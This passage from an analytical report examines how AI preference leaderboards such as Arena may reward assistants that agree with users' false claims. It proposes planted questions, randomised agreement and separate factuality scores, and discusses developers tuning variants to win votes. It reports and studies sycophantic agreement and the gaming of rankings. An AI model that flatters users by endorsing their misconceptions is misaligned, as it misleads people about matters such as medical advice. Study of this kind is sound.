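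Participants called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing the overall winner. Most people apparently could not see a difference in trustworthiness after a short conversation. Allowing ties reflects their judgments more honestly than a forced choice would, but a leaderboard would need about two and a half times as many comparisons to get as many decisive answers on trust as on the overall winner. The tie rate also doesn't show whether participants favored the model that agreed with them in the other 35% of comparisons.

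*Style Over Substance* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. Its evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The researchers then replaced the single score with a separate ranking for each quality. This considerably improved the judgments of AI judges, especially on factual accuracy, but not significantly those of crowdworkers. Asking about accuracy separately does not help if people cannot tell which answer is accurate.

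Representative panels address a different problem, which is that Arena's voters choose to take part and may be younger or more technical than the people who will use the models. The HUMAINE study found that age divided participants' preferences more than any other demographic trait it examined, so a leaderboard whose voters were mostly young could rank models differently from how older people would.

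But a panel that matches the census still consists of people rating replies to their own prompts. If agreement adds a point to everyone's rating, reweighting the age groups does not remove that point. Reweighting reduces the agreement effect only if some groups reward agreement less than others and Arena has too few people from those groups. Community Alignment's small gap may partly reflect such a difference between annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative annotators for this reason, and also suggest checking that a dataset does not reward agreement most when users need correcting.

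### Planted questions with known answers

A leaderboard could mix in prompts containing claims whose validity the evaluator already knows. Researchers have done part of this work outside the arenas. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that invite a model to agree with an invented user. Each is labelled for the validity of its claim, the stakes and how open the user seems to disagreement. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 fixed scenarios covering honesty, manipulation and other behaviour, using an AI scorer checked against human judges.

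Such tests measure whether a model endorses false claims without relying on voters' opinions, but they do not measure what users think of the model. Evaluators could learn this by including the same questions in battles. If voters chose the response that endorsed the misconception in 60% of these battles, the evaluator would know how far to distrust votes on similar subjects. The evaluator could also compare models by how often they won with a correct answer.

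The voters would have to hold the misconception in the prompt themselves. Someone who reads a stranger's false claim has less at stake than someone who typed it, so the measured effect would otherwise probably be too small. An evaluator could record people's opinions in advance and assign each person prompts that match their mistakes.

Planting questions requires many votes. Estimating one model's win rate on them to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 votes. If one battle in 50 contained a planted question, the model would need about 50,000 votes in total. Developers would also learn the questions and could train on them, so the evaluator would have to keep replacing them.

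Planted questions can also test how assistants behave when they remember facts about their users, as many now do. Anonymous battles mostly miss this. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A leaderboard whose models know nothing about the voter may therefore understate how often assistants agree inappropriately in daily use.

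### Randomising agreement inside the leaderboard

An arena has enough traffic to randomise agreement continuously. In a small share of battles, its operators could have the same model write both responses, with instructions to side with the user where it reasonably can in one and to judge the user's claim on its merits in the other. Differences in general ability could not then explain the votes, although differences in tone and arguments still could, as in the laboratory experiments.

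A leaderboard could also hide the user's opinion from the models in a random half of battles. Suppose a model wins 54% of its battles when the opinion is shown and 50% when it is hidden. The difference is about 28 rating points, and it measures what the model gains by adapting to the user. Honest agreement doesn't add to this gain, because a model that correctly says antibiotics don't kill viruses will agree with an informed user in both halves. Not all of the 28 points would come from flattery, since a user's opinion can reveal what they already understand, and adapting to that is useful.

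For its Agent Arena ranking, Arena already assigns a model to each session at random and compares the results. It plans to randomise other components too, including the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation). If one of those prompts told the model to put accuracy before agreement, Arena could measure the instruction's separate effects on users' praise and on their success.

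Any experiment that makes an assistant agree with false claims will mislead some users. The leaderboard's operators could tell those users the truth after they vote, or limit the experiment to matters of opinion, though they would then learn less about factual mistakes.

### Accuracy reported beside preference

In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. An AI system extracts claims from the models' responses, and several verifiers check each one against the web. By then Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Factuality counts for 25% of the combined ranking by default, which Arena says is enough to keep inaccurate models from the top.

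This provides much of what a correction for agreement needs. An assistant will lose credit for claiming that antibiotics kill cold viruses, even if the user votes for its answer. However, the verifiers check only the assistant's own claims, so they can miss a user's false belief that the assistant leaves uncorrected. An assistant that explains how many antibiotic tablets to take for a cold, without mentioning viruses, may make only true statements. A web search also can't settle who was at fault in a quarrel. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is very pedantic and may not match what people find useful.

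Combining preference and factuality into one score lets a high result on one make up for a low result on the other. If the ranking behaved roughly like a weighted average, a 20-point lead in preference would offset a 60-point deficit in factuality. Listing the scores in separate columns would let readers see both. A single score would have hidden the mismatch between accuracy and trust that Naveed and Fain found.

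Arena's agent rankings already list task completion separately from praise and complaints, so readers can compare how well a model completes tasks with how much it pleases users. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November 2026, 107 points ahead of the next model. On task completion alone, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 was narrowly ahead, at 1,346 against 1,338. However, task completion depends partly on users' opinions. When Arena introduced the agent leaderboard, it measured success by whether the user clicked to approve the result.

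### The case for leaving preference alone

Some people would object to all of these adjustments because a preference leaderboard is valuable for reporting what people prefer without letting experts overrule them. Arena describes its rankings as "grounded in community judgment, not static benchmarks". On this view, if users like an assistant that supports them, an evaluator who adjusts for that preference is replacing the users' standards with the evaluator's own. Li and colleagues admit that what counts as a confounder, a factor to be adjusted away, is partly a matter of interpretation. Someone who values clear formatting could fairly complain that style control removes a real merit.

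The objection is strong where the user is the best judge. If someone wants encouragement before a job interview and votes for the response that gives it, no adjustment should treat that vote as a mistake.

It is weaker when the preference rests on a false belief. The user with the cold wants to recover and avoid needless side effects, and votes for the assistant that endorsed the tablets because they think the tablets will help. Counting that vote as a preference for bad medical advice misreads what the user wants. A vote cast before the outcome is known reflects a prediction as well as a preference, as did the immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment.

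Leaderboards describe users' taste, but developers also use them to choose which model to release, and readers take the top model to be the best. Most readers already see an adjusted ranking, because the default text ranking adjusts for style. To respect objections to adjustment, a leaderboard can publish the raw ranking next to one adjusted for agreement with invalid claims, and state what each one measures.

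### Gaming the rankings

Developers have an incentive to find whatever wins votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. The experimental version was among the models that lost rank under sentiment control, which suggests that part of its appeal was its tone.

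Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticised how the leaderboard treated different developers. They had submitted their own model and noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than commercial models. In a passage Willison quotes, they explain that when they asked why, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the top scorer is usually one that happened to get favourable votes.

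Arena replied that the effect is small. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to the score, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Its current policy is to mark such a score as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes.

Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for how much a variant agrees with users. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are equally good but differ in agreeableness, which makes their leaderboard scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 1,000 votes each, random error has a standard deviation of about 10 points. On average, the top scorer will appear about 22 points better than the typical variant. Fresh votes will remove the roughly 18 points that are due to luck but leave the 4 or 5 that come from agreeing with voters.

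More votes make this selection more effective, because the developer can identify the most agreeable variant more reliably. With 10,000 votes for each variant, the part of the winner's lead due to luck would shrink to about 3 points, but the lasting gain from agreement would rise to about 8.
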